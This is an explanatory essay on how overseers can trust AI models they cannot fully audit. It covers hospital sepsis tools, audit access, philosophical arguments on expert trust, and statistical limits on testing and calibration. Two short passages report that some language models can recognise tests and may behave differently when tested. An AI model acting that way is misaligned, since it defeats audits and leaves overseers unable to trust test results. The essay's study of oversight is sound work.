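# Trusting AI models that overseers cannot fully audit, and the risks of relying on credentials and sophistication

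## What it means to rely on a model that nobody can fully check

An overseer is a person or body responsible for approving, supervising or correcting an AI system, such as a doctor, manager, auditor or regulator. Overseers can see what a modern AI model outputs, but they often cannot trace the reasons for it, which makes the model opaque to them. They still rely on opaque models, based on test scores, past performance, auditors' reports and the developers' reputations. Hospitals, banks, courts and AI companies all have to decide when this reliance is reasonable, and whether a distinguished developer or a more complex model makes it safer.

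A hospital manager might have to decide whether to switch on a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model reads each patient's record, computes a risk score and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. Such decisions are now routine. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reported that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI tied to their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

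The manager has test scores, which show how well the model separated patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, in the data available to the developer. She may also have results from hospitals that already use the model. She may have an audit report, in which someone who did not build the system or organisation examines it against stated questions or standards. She knows the developer's name, which is a credential, meaning a sign of competence that anyone can see without checking the work, like a degree, a prize or a famous backer. The model may also come with an explanation of each alert, such as a list of the readings that raised a patient's score. This explanation is another output rather than a direct view of the model's workings, so somebody would have to check whether it matches the computation behind the score.

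She can do some verification, which means checking a claim directly by testing, measuring or proving it instead of accepting someone's word. Her staff could run the model silently on last year's admissions and count the cases it catches and the false alarms it raises. That would show how accurate it was on those patients, but not why it scored them as it did, so she would still be guessing about patients unlike last year's.

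Since January 2025, certified health-record software in American hospitals has had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users for any predictive tool it offers. These include who built and funded the tool, which patients it is meant for, its known risks, the data it learned from, and how the developer validated it and will maintain it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a blog about medicine and AI. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

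### Why the model is opaque

A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. If a sepsis program warns when a patient's temperature passes 38 degrees and heart rate passes 90, an engineer can trace a strange alert to the line that caused it.

A neural network has no such line. It turns the patient's record into a row of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and puts each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results go to another layer, which repeats the process with its own weights. In symbols, a layer computes *h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *x* is the incoming row of numbers, *W* and *b* hold the weights, and *f* is the simple function. The largest networks have billions of weights, and nobody chooses their values. Training starts with random weights, compares the network's output with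 the right answer on many examples, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Engineers choose the data, the network's layout and the measure of error, but training sets the weights that produce its behaviour.

A model's developers can print out every weight and still not know why the model gave a patient a score of 0.8. A single weight means little on its own because it contributes to many outputs. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal activity, provides partial explanations, but no one has a complete account of how a large network works.

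Trade secrecy and a lack of training can also make a model opaque to an overseer. A company can sell a formula that would fit on one page without disclosing it, and an overseer with no training in statistics may be unable to judge the formula even if she sees it. A good deal of hospital software is probably opaque to its buyers for these more ordinary reasons, since the predictive AI that Chang and colleagues counted includes models built with traditional statistical methods. Disclosure removes the secrecy, and a hired statistician makes up for the lack of training. Neither helps much with a large network, because the developer's own staff do not fully understand it either.

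A model's sophistication, meaning its technical complexity, is also distinct from its accuracy. A network with a billion weights may predict sepsis no better than the one-page formula, and it is certainly harder to check.

### What an auditor can look at

An auditor usually has more skill than the manager and may get past some of the secrecy, depending on the auditor's access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine the weights and internal activity. According to Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, this allows stronger attacks (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), more thorough interpretation, and fine-tuning, which is further training of the model by the auditor. They also describe outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's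 code, data, documentation and internal test findings. For a sepsis model, this third kind of access might matter most, because somebody at the developer had to decide which past patients counted as having had sepsis, and neither the outputs nor the weights would reveal a bad decision.

The term "white-box access" has no settled meaning. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses it to include the training procedure and source code, though usually not the training data. It ranks black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, and argues that auditors need at least that much because it yields evidence about the actual system, partly because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. This seems fair for a sepsis score, provided the hospital runs the version that was tested on similar patients. It is less safe for current language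 models, because some can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave differently when tested. Researchers usually call this ability to recognize tests "evaluation awareness".

Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. If the manager's report leaves these out, she learns little more than that an audit took place.

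*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for the companies that build the most capable models. It defines an audit as one in which a third party with deep access to non-public information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from lower levels where auditors rely more on what the company provides to a highest level where they could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judge that the best current practice reaches the lowest level and that the top two are not yet feasible.

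### Who relies on whom

The nurse who gets the alert relies on the hospital to have approved a sound tool. The hospital relies on the vendor, and perhaps on an auditor. The vendor may have built its product on another company's model, and the auditor relies partly on the developer's documents. Everyone involved has some reason to assume that someone else has checked the model.

In Chang and colleagues' survey, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the company that supplied their record system. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 82% said they evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models, and 71% said they evaluated all or most. After installation, 79% monitored at least some models and 58% monitored all or most. Perhaps more important, 15% did not know whether their hospital evaluated accuracy at all, so only about 3% said that it did not. The survey was meant to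 be answered by whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer.

University of Minnesota researchers, using the 2023 round of the same survey, found that well-resourced hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models than hospitals that used external developers. This finding would fit hospitals trusting a known supplier's name instead of checking its models. The researchers offer a simpler explanation, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, that building and evaluating a model take similar expertise. A hospital without that expertise would buy its models and leave them unchecked, whatever it thought of the vendor. The survey data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

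In the 2024 round, 74% of hospitals held several bodies accountable for evaluation, which is also hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues liken the arrangement to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each form a line of defence. It could equally mean that several committees each assume another has done the evaluation.

Reliance can also be circular. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes both sides of the problem. Organisations that deploy a system, and the people it affects, may assume that human operators will catch any anomaly. The operators, faced with specialised data, may feel unqualified to challenge the system and defer to its apparent expertise. In the sepsis case, the manager approves the model expecting nurses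 to spot bad alerts, and the nurses follow the alerts because the manager approved the model.

Two terms describe the nurses' errors. Overreliance is accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when a nurse sees no alert and so does not look closely at the patient.

Regulators are part of the chain too. In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health-record software, finalised a rule that ended the model card requirement. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as reducing the burden on developers. According to Nonalgorithmic, the office argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment,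 and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. Yet many of the tools inside health-record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), developers also no longer face certification audits of how they watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and practice change.

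FDA clearance may rest on less evidence than a buyer would suppose. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion piece by a company founder in The Regulatory Review, reports that randomised trials support under 2% of cleared AI devices. In response to ONC's point about clinicians, both this piece and Nonalgorithmic argue that the cards' real readers were the hospital's buyers and safety committees. The manager can still write the 31 items into her purchase contract if her hospital has the bargaining power to get them and the staff to read them.

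Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if that model has been audited too.

### Two questions

Nobody fully checks everything they depend on, and a hospital that required it would have to close its pharmacy and lifts as well as shut down its software. It is difficult to decide which substitutes for checking provide real information about a model, and how much information a given use requires. The same evidence from the same vendor might be enough for a tool that fills appointment slots but far too little for a sepsis alert. The aim is calibration, which means that the overseer's trust matches the system's reliability.

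Credentials and sophistication can affect how likely a model is to fail, how soon anyone notices, and how much harm the failure does, and they may improve one of these while worsening another. If a model has a serious flaw with probability *p*, the flaw does harm *h* each week, and staff take *T* weeks to notice it, the expected harm is *p* × *h* × *T*. In an invented example, an unknown vendor's model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, but a hospital is wary of it and would find the flaw in four weeks, so the expected harm is 0.8 weeks' worth. A famous vendor's model has a 10% chance, but the hospital checks it less carefully and would take twelve weeks, so the expected harm is 1.2 weeks' worth. The credential was accurate, since the famous vendor did build the better model, but relying on it left the hospital worse off. If the hospital had checked this model as carefully as the unknown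 vendor's, the expected harm would have been 0.4 weeks' worth.

A flawed model does more harm the more widely it is used. Of the 2,080 hospitals in Chang and colleagues' 2024 sample, 1,197 used the same market-leading health record vendor, and 90% of that group used predictive AI. One flawed model from a vendor that large could affect hundreds of hospitals at once.

Detecting problems with a model depends on someone keeping records. A Medicare pilot uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate was 84% after human clinical review. Nonalgorithmic points out that outsiders know this only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained them through a lawsuit.

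Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions about relying on a model that nobody can fully check. Philosophical argument can establish what would count as a good reason to trust such a model, but not how often real overseers have one. Mathematics can set limits on what any amount of testing could show. In experiments, researchers can attach an expert's name to a piece of advice, hold its accuracy fixed and see whether people check it less. They can also plant a known flaw in a model and count the auditors who find it. These experiments isolate the effect on detection, but usually in short tasks with little at stake. Field studies observe real staff making decisions with real stakes, but hospitals that buy from famous vendors also differ from other hospitals in many other ways, which makes the effect of the vendor's reputation hard to isolate.

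Case histories are most useful for showing how a failure went unnoticed and what damage it did. They are poor evidence of how likely such failures are, because people write them about disasters. For example, there are several books about Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998 with two Nobel laureates among its partners, but people rarely write about well-credentialed funds that had ordinary years.

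## Arguments about when to trust an expert or a model one cannot check

Philosophers were arguing about reliance on experts well before people had to rely on neural networks. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked whether someone can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it. For example, he believed relativity theory was correct, although he lacked the mathematics to read the books that supported it.

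Hardwig thought a layperson could rationally believe a claim on an expert's word. A layperson who has no evidence for the claim can still have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it, for example that the expert has studied the question systematically for years. In his view, this makes the layperson's belief rational even if the layperson has not done the research, could never learn to do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. Otherwise, he pointed out, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more.

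Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, and one group then spent about 60 analysing a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from.

Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson usually defers to the expert. The layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether they are any good. He allowed exceptions where the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Suspicions of this kind matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument whatever the motives behind it. If experts disagree and the layperson cannot rank them, the layperson should suspend judgement or admit that any choice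 between them has no rational basis.

Hardwig also held that a chain of people who each trust the next must end with someone who has the evidence. That condition fails if the hospital manager and her nurses each rely on the other to have checked the sepsis model. Large neural networks add another difficulty, because nobody can fully explain an individual score. The developer's staff may still have good evidence that the model's scores have been accurate for patients like the one being scored. Hardwig's argument can justify the manager in taking their word for this, but they are selling the model, and that is one of his reasons for not deferring.

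### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered how a novice can choose between two experts. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and their track records. The manager might need all five if a vendor told her its model was safe and an auditor told her the model missed too many cases.

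A non-expert watching a vendor and an auditor debate probably cannot judge their technical arguments directly. Goldman suggests that she can judge them indirectly by how the debate goes. If the auditor answers every point the vendor makes, and the vendor never answers the auditor's, this is some sign that the auditor knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because coaching can produce them too. The same caution applies to an AI model's explanation of its own output, since a language model can write fluently whether or not it is right.

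Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Certifiers award them to people who have mastered the methods, and accept the facts, that the certifiers consider fundamental. A credential therefore reflects any mistake the certifiers share. With AI, what the certifiers examined also differs from what the buyer needs to know. A research prize shows that other researchers admire the winner's work, but the prize committee did not examine how the winner's product performs on a particular hospital's patients. An auditor's accreditation has the same weakness if the accrediting body has never checked whether its members find faults.

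Evidence about interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may come from companies choosing to study their more promising drugs rather than from bias, but it is still a good reason for the manager to ask who chose and paid the auditor. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for her to spot. If AI researchers generally overstate their results to attract funding, a second researcher will tend to confirm what the first one said.

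Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice can therefore check an expert's old predictions without becoming an expert. Sepsis predictions can be checked in a similar way, since the hospital usually learns within days which patients became ill. But if a patient got antibiotics after an alert and stayed well, the alert could have been either a success or a false alarm. The record also covers only one version of the model. A developer's record with earlier models is some evidence of its competence, much as Goldman treats a proven expert's reputation as evidence for the people that expert trains, but retraining can introduce faults that no earlier version had.

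Researchers disagree about how much credentials are worth without such a record. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi cites evidence that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgements, or even than chance. This seems too broad a claim to apply to astronomers, who predict eclipses correctly. It is more worrying for fields where experts rarely find out whether they were right, which may include forecasting how a new AI model will behave in new conditions.

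### What a credential is worth

Less careful checking can cancel out the benefit of a credential across a whole market, as in the example of the famous vendor. Suppose that 10% of models have a serious fault, and that 90% of sound models and 60% of faulty ones have a credential, such as a famous developer's name. Of 1,000 models, 810 sound ones and 60 faulty ones have the credential. The chance that a model with the credential has a serious fault is therefore 60/870, or about 6.9%, compared with 10% for all models.

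Now suppose a review catches 80% of faults. If overseers review every model, 20 of the 1,000 go into use with an undetected fault. If they review every model without the credential but only half of those with it, the number rises to 44.

| | Models | Faulty before review | Undetected faults if overseers review all models | Undetected faults if they review half of those with the credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
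| With the credential | 870 | 60 (6.9%) | 12 (1.4%) | 36 (4.1%) |
| Without it | 130 | 40 (30.8%) | 8 (6.2%) | 8 (6.2%) |
| All models | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 20 (2.0%) | 44 (4.4%) |

The damage would be hard to notice from experience. Models with the credential still do better than the others, at 4.1% against 6.2%, so overseers who compared the two groups would conclude they were right to trust the credential, even though the total number of undetected faults has more than doubled.

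The credential does help if reviewers are scarce. The half-review policy takes 565 reviews. If overseers could do only that many and picked the models at random, about 55 faulty models would get through, compared with 44 when they use the credential to decide what to skip. So the harm comes from doing fewer reviews than they could have done. These numbers are invented, and experiments would have to show whether people do check prestigious work less.

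Expected loss also depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 1,000, and a model with the credential serves 100,000 patients while a model without it serves 10,000. Before any review, the second model is more than four times as likely to be faulty, but reviewing the first prevents more harm on average, about 5.5 patients (6.9% × 80% × 100) compared with about 2.5 (30.8% × 80% × 10). A famous developer's model may well deserve the first review because so many people will use it.

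### When a second endorsement adds little

Buyers often see several endorsements at once, such as an auditor's report, a well-known investor and a list of other customers. Goldman used probability theory to work out when a second endorsement should count. Let *H* be the claim that the model is sound, and let *X* and *Y* be endorsements from two experts. Together they multiply the odds that the model is sound by

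P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*) × P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)

The first fraction is the strength of the first endorsement alone. With the figures above, it is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. The second fraction is what the second endorsement adds, given the first. If the second expert endorses every model the first endorses, the fraction's numerator and denominator are both 1, so the second endorsement adds nothing. An expert who follows the first only 40% of the time also adds nothing, if that rate is the same for sound and faulty models.

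A second, independent endorsement of the same quality would multiply the odds by 1.5 again and cut the chance of a fault from 6.9% to 4.7%. If the second expert instead copies the first expert 80% of the time and otherwise judges independently, the chance falls only to 6.5%. A third and fourth endorser who copied the first would not lower it further.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. At least one kind of follower's opinion should count. A hospital group, for example, might adopt a model without testing it, but only after carefully comparing its vendor with a dozen others. Its choice is evidence that the vendor is reliable, and therefore indirect evidence that the model is sound. Such a follower is more likely to endorse when *H* is true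 than when it is false, so the second fraction in the formula is above 1. Goldman's mathematics can accommodate this case, although his talk of gurus and blind followers makes it easy to overlook.

Goldman allows that a second expert can begin with the first expert's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. An auditor who reads the developer's test results can add information in this way. The manager should ask whether this auditor would have refused to sign if the model had been faulty. A list of forty other hospitals that use the model adds very little evidence if they all bought it because of the same report.

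### Trusting a process nobody can follow

Hardwig's physicists could at least have traced each number in their paper to a colleague who understood it. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that computers had changed this. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they take too many steps for any person or group to follow.

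By these definitions, a large neural network is essentially opaque, but a secret one-page formula is not. The network is also harder to understand than many simulations because its weights have no labels. The programmers of a weather simulation know which variable stands for air pressure, even if they cannot follow the arithmetic. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person examining them. If that is right, hiring a more skilled auditor will not always remove the opacity.

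Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that people can gain knowledge from a simulation even if it is opaque to them. If people had to survey every step of a simulation before believing its results, they could never believe any. The paper starts instead from process reliabilism, a theory on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. In an example the paper borrows, a good cup of espresso makes the next cup likely to be good if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made the first cup by luck. Under their version, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation reliably gives trustworthy results. Unlike standard process reliabilism, it also requires anyone who calls a checking method reliable to give reasons for thinking so.

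Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reliability. The first is verification and validation, where "verification" has the narrow sense of showing that the program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and "validation" means comparing its results with the world. The second is robustness, meaning that differently built models agree. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed well on when it would peak, though they differed by 5 to 10% on how many people it would infect. The third is a history of successful and failed uses, and the fourth is expert knowledge. They call expert knowledge a rather weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic, but they think it counts for more in fields like climate science, where data are scarce. On this view, the developer's reputation would be a poor substitute for the sepsis model's results.

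Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, though some parts of it apply to neural networks better than others. A network that predicts sepsis isn't built on a theory of sepsis, so checking that its code does the arithmetic correctly reveals little about whether its predictions are right. Agreement between two networks is weak evidence if they learned from the same flawed records. Trust in the network must therefore rest mostly on validation and past use, and both depend on new patients resembling the old ones.

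Reliability is also an average. A model that is right 99% of the time might make its few errors on the patients whom errors would harm most, and "mostly true" does not distinguish these errors from harmless ones. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot measure how much reliability each source provides. They also acknowledge leaving open where the chain of reliable methods ends, since each method used as a check must itself be checked.

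### The case for models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that overseers should often refuse to rely on a model they cannot check, because there is no reason to accept an opaque model when one that people can understand performs just as well. She thinks equally good understandable models exist far more often than most researchers assume, at least for data in meaningful columns, such as age, test results or number of arrests.

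Her own experience came from predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1% in performance. Understanding the results led to bigger gains because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. After several rounds of corrections, the most accurate models were simple ones.

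Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. She compares it with a model that predicts arrest within two years if any of three rules applies: the person is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them and the errors are independent, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this, whereas they could see from the three rules that the simpler model ignores it too.

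The COMPAS example supports disclosing models more directly than it supports using simple ones. Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS without machine learning and that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. Her case against complex models depends more on the grid project and on her general claim about structured data.

Rudin is equally critical of methods that add an explanation to an opaque model. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it matched the original perfectly, users would not need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are. Even when its predictions match, it may use different information. If the original uses age and criminal record, the imitation might use race, because race correlates with both. For images, explanations often highlight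 the regions that influenced the network. In one of Rudin's examples, the highlighted regions were almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody be allowed to deploy an opaque model when an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. She conceded that some high-stakes tasks might need a completely opaque model, though she had not come across such a task.

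Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, replies that nobody can guarantee that an equally good transparent model exists, especially once speed and scale count as part of the task. Large language models have made this reply much stronger. No interpretable model can summarise a patient's notes or write software nearly as well, so Rudin's rule would allow opaque models for those tasks. The rule would still apply to a sepsis score that uses temperature, heart rate and laboratory results, where a hospital can ask the vendor how the score compares with an interpretable model.

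A defender of computational reliabilism could also object that a readable model may be wrong and an unreadable one right, so overseers should measure both. Rudin would answer that measurement misses some faults that reading would expose. She cites a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of equipment and not the patient's disease. Such a network could do well in every test at hospitals that use the equipment in the same way. A test at a different hospital might have caught the problem, but only if someone had thought to run it.

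### Doctors as the comparison

Some philosophers think these demands hold AI to a higher standard than people. As Ross describes the dispute, Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that proposed rules would require more transparency from AI than is normal or necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that there may be a double standard but that it is appropriate. Human reasoning is hard to inspect too. Crooked Timber (2026), an academic blog, points out that people cannot access many of their own brain processes.

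Ross thinks both sides should compare AI with specialists instead of ordinary people. People can expect an ordinary person to give an explanation that makes sense to them, but patients do not expect this from a specialist. They trust doctors because medical boards examine them, license them and can take the licence away. Ross sees transparency mainly as a proxy for trustworthiness, which similar institutions could establish without transparency.

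If opaque AI could seriously affect people's welfare, she asks whether a transparent process could do the job equally well. If not, the benefits of using the AI must still outweigh the harm from failure and from leaving the job undone. She expects these conditions to rule out many existing uses. Where experts would seek a second opinion, she suggests building several models with different designs and training data to see whether they agree. As with human endorsements, agreement helps only to the extent that the models do not share the same errors.

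However, the comparison with doctors is imperfect because a specialist's reasoning is opaque to the patient but much less so to other specialists. Examiners can ask a candidate why she chose one diagnosis over another and know enough to judge the answer. Nobody can yet question a large network in this way, because the explanations it generates may not match its computation. Ross acknowledges that institutions for certifying AI are also young. She suggests that "epochs" might stand in for the years over which a profession proves itself. But an epoch is one pass through the training data, and a thousand passes through the same records do not show how a model handles a new patient.

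A hospital could therefore apply the same standard to a doctor and a model but ask for different evidence from each. It can question the doctor about a difficult case, while it can run the model on ten thousand old cases in an afternoon, or alter a single reading to see whether the score changes, which it could never do with a doctor. These tests make up for the questions that the hospital cannot usefully ask the model, so requiring them only of the model is not a double standard.

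## Mathematical limits on what testing can show

Suppose a hospital runs a model on ten thousand old cases and finds no serious errors. The model may still make rare errors that the test might have missed. The rule of three, a standard result in statistics, gives an upper bound on their rate. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For ten thousand cases, the upper bound is about 3 in 10,000.

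The rule follows from the chance that all *n* trials succeed, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if each fails with probability *p*. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all *n* trials.

By this rule, a bound of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. If a doctor spent five minutes checking each result, the work would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time employment. A single failure among the 300,000 would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 100,000, and the hospital would need about 474,000 trials in total to bring it back to 1 in 100,000. Even that rate may be too high for a popular model, because a model that answers ten million questions a day would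 fail 100 times a day.

Only cases where the failure could have happened count as trials. A sepsis model can only miss sepsis in patients who develop it. If a hospital has 300 such patients a year, a year without a miss shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take ten years without a miss, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

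### When the bound fails

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. An auditor might write 300 questions and reword each one a thousand times, giving her 300,000 tests. If the model gets either all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, she has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1% instead of 1 in 100,000.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 99% of a hospital's patients are like those in the test and 1% are not, perhaps because they come from a new clinic. After 300,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate for the 99% is below 1 in 100,000, but the trials put no limit on the rate for the other 1%. The model could fail on all of those patients, so the overall rate could be about 1%, a thousand times the bound. The bound also doesn't hold if a model behaves differently when it detects a test, as some current language models may.

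Selective reporting can also defeat the rule. Suppose a vendor tests 20 versions of a model, each with a 5% chance of a clean run. If the runs are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be clean, and the vendor can publish that one. A hospital should therefore ask how many versions the vendor tested and, ideally, run its own test on the version it will use.

### Testing a model's confidence

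Many models give a confidence level with each answer, and a hospital could use it to send doubtful cases to a doctor. This works well only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studied how precisely an auditor can measure calibration.

The calibration gap at a given level of confidence is the model's accuracy at that level minus the confidence. Calibration error is the average absolute size of the gap over all answers. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half its answers and 70% confident in the rest, and is right 80% of the time in both groups. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%, but its calibration error is 10 percentage points, because it is overconfident by 10 points in the first group and underconfident by 10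 points in the second.

Wang's main formula uses three other quantities. The error rate, *ε*, is the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The sample size, *m*, is the number of test cases for which the auditor knows the right answer. The smoothness constant, *L*, limits how fast the gap can change with confidence. If *L* is 1, the gap at 90% confidence can differ from the gap at 80% by at most 10 percentage points. When an auditor tests a random sample of cases, even the best method of estimating calibration error will, in the worst case, be off by an amount that scales as

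(*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3)

The auditor can sort the cases into *B* bins by confidence and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. The gap between them can vary by up to *L*/*B* within a bin, so overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in a wide bin. Narrow bins hold few cases, which adds noise of about √(*εB*/*m*). Because the auditor ignores the sign of each gap, this noise looks like miscalibration instead of averaging out. The best number of bins makes the two errors equally large, which gives the cube root.

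With 10,000 cases, an error rate of 5% and *L* = 1, the auditor would use about 58 bins of roughly 170 cases each. Each problem then contributes an error of about 0.017, matching the formula before constants. An auditor who measured a calibration error of 0.03 could not tell whether the true figure was closer to 0.01 or 0.05.

Larger calibration errors are easy to find. Wang tested Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The model was 96% confident on average but right only 84% of the time. Its calibration error was 0.118, far above the formula's figure of 0.025 for that test. These results clearly show that the model was overconfident, but researchers could not use the exam to reliably rank two models whose calibration errors differed by 0.01.

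### Are better models harder to audit?

Wang's summary of the result, "better models are harder to audit", is true only relative to the model's error rate, *ε*. The formula's value falls as *ε* falls, so an auditor can measure a better model's calibration more precisely in absolute terms. But *ε* falls faster, so the auditor needs more cases to make the formula's value small compared with *ε*. The table uses *L* = 1 and leaves out constants.

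| Error rate *ε* | Uncertainty with 10,000 random cases | Random cases needed to make the uncertainty equal *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.017 | 400 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 1,000,000 |

Wang also finds a threshold near *mε* = 1, below which no method can detect miscalibration about as large as the error rate itself. Here *mε* is the number of errors the auditor should expect to see. Suppose a model claims to be wrong once in 10,000 cases, and the auditor tests 10,000. She has a 37% chance of seeing no errors if the claim is true and a 14% chance if the model is wrong twice as often, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two. She could easily catch a much larger discrepancy, such as a 5% error rate, which would produce about five errors in the first hundred cases.

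According to Wang, auditors can do much better if they choose the test cases. Running a model usually costs less than finding the right answers, so an auditor could run it on a large pool of cases and pay experts to answer only those at certain levels of confidence. The auditor would use half her budget to find where the model is overconfident or underconfident. Once she knew the direction of the gap, she could average over many cases without mistaking noise for miscalibration. The uncertainty then scales as √(*ε*/*m*) and no longer depends on *L*. In the example with 10,000 cases and a 5% error rate, it falls from 0.017 to about 0.002. Matching that with random cases would take about 4.5 million cases by the first formula.

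In Wang's experiment on MMLU, 2,000 chosen questions were enough to measure three models' calibration error to within about 0.01. However, one step in the proof is weak because it assumes we can tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident except within a narrow range of confidence levels. If a model's confidence differs very slightly from its accuracy everywhere, this could be unclear at almost every level.

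The first formula is better supported, though Wang has not proved it exactly. The proof that no method can do better includes a logarithmic correction, which makes the proven limit somewhat lower than the formula for large samples. It also assumes that many of the model's confidence scores are close to its average accuracy. The auditor does not know *L* and has to estimate it from the same data. For Llama-3.1-405B, the estimate was 1.41, with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.02.

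Most importantly, the formula is about calibration. Accuracy is easier to measure, to within about 0.006 on MMLU. Wang reports that 77% of the comparisons between three models on MMLU's 57 subjects were noise, but that figure compares differences in accuracy with the uncertainty for calibration, which is higher. When Wang used the uncertainty for accuracy on 64 comparisons of published scores, only 23% were too close to call or borderline. The formula also doesn't apply to an auditor looking for an example of dangerous behaviour, since one is enough to prove that the behaviour is possible.

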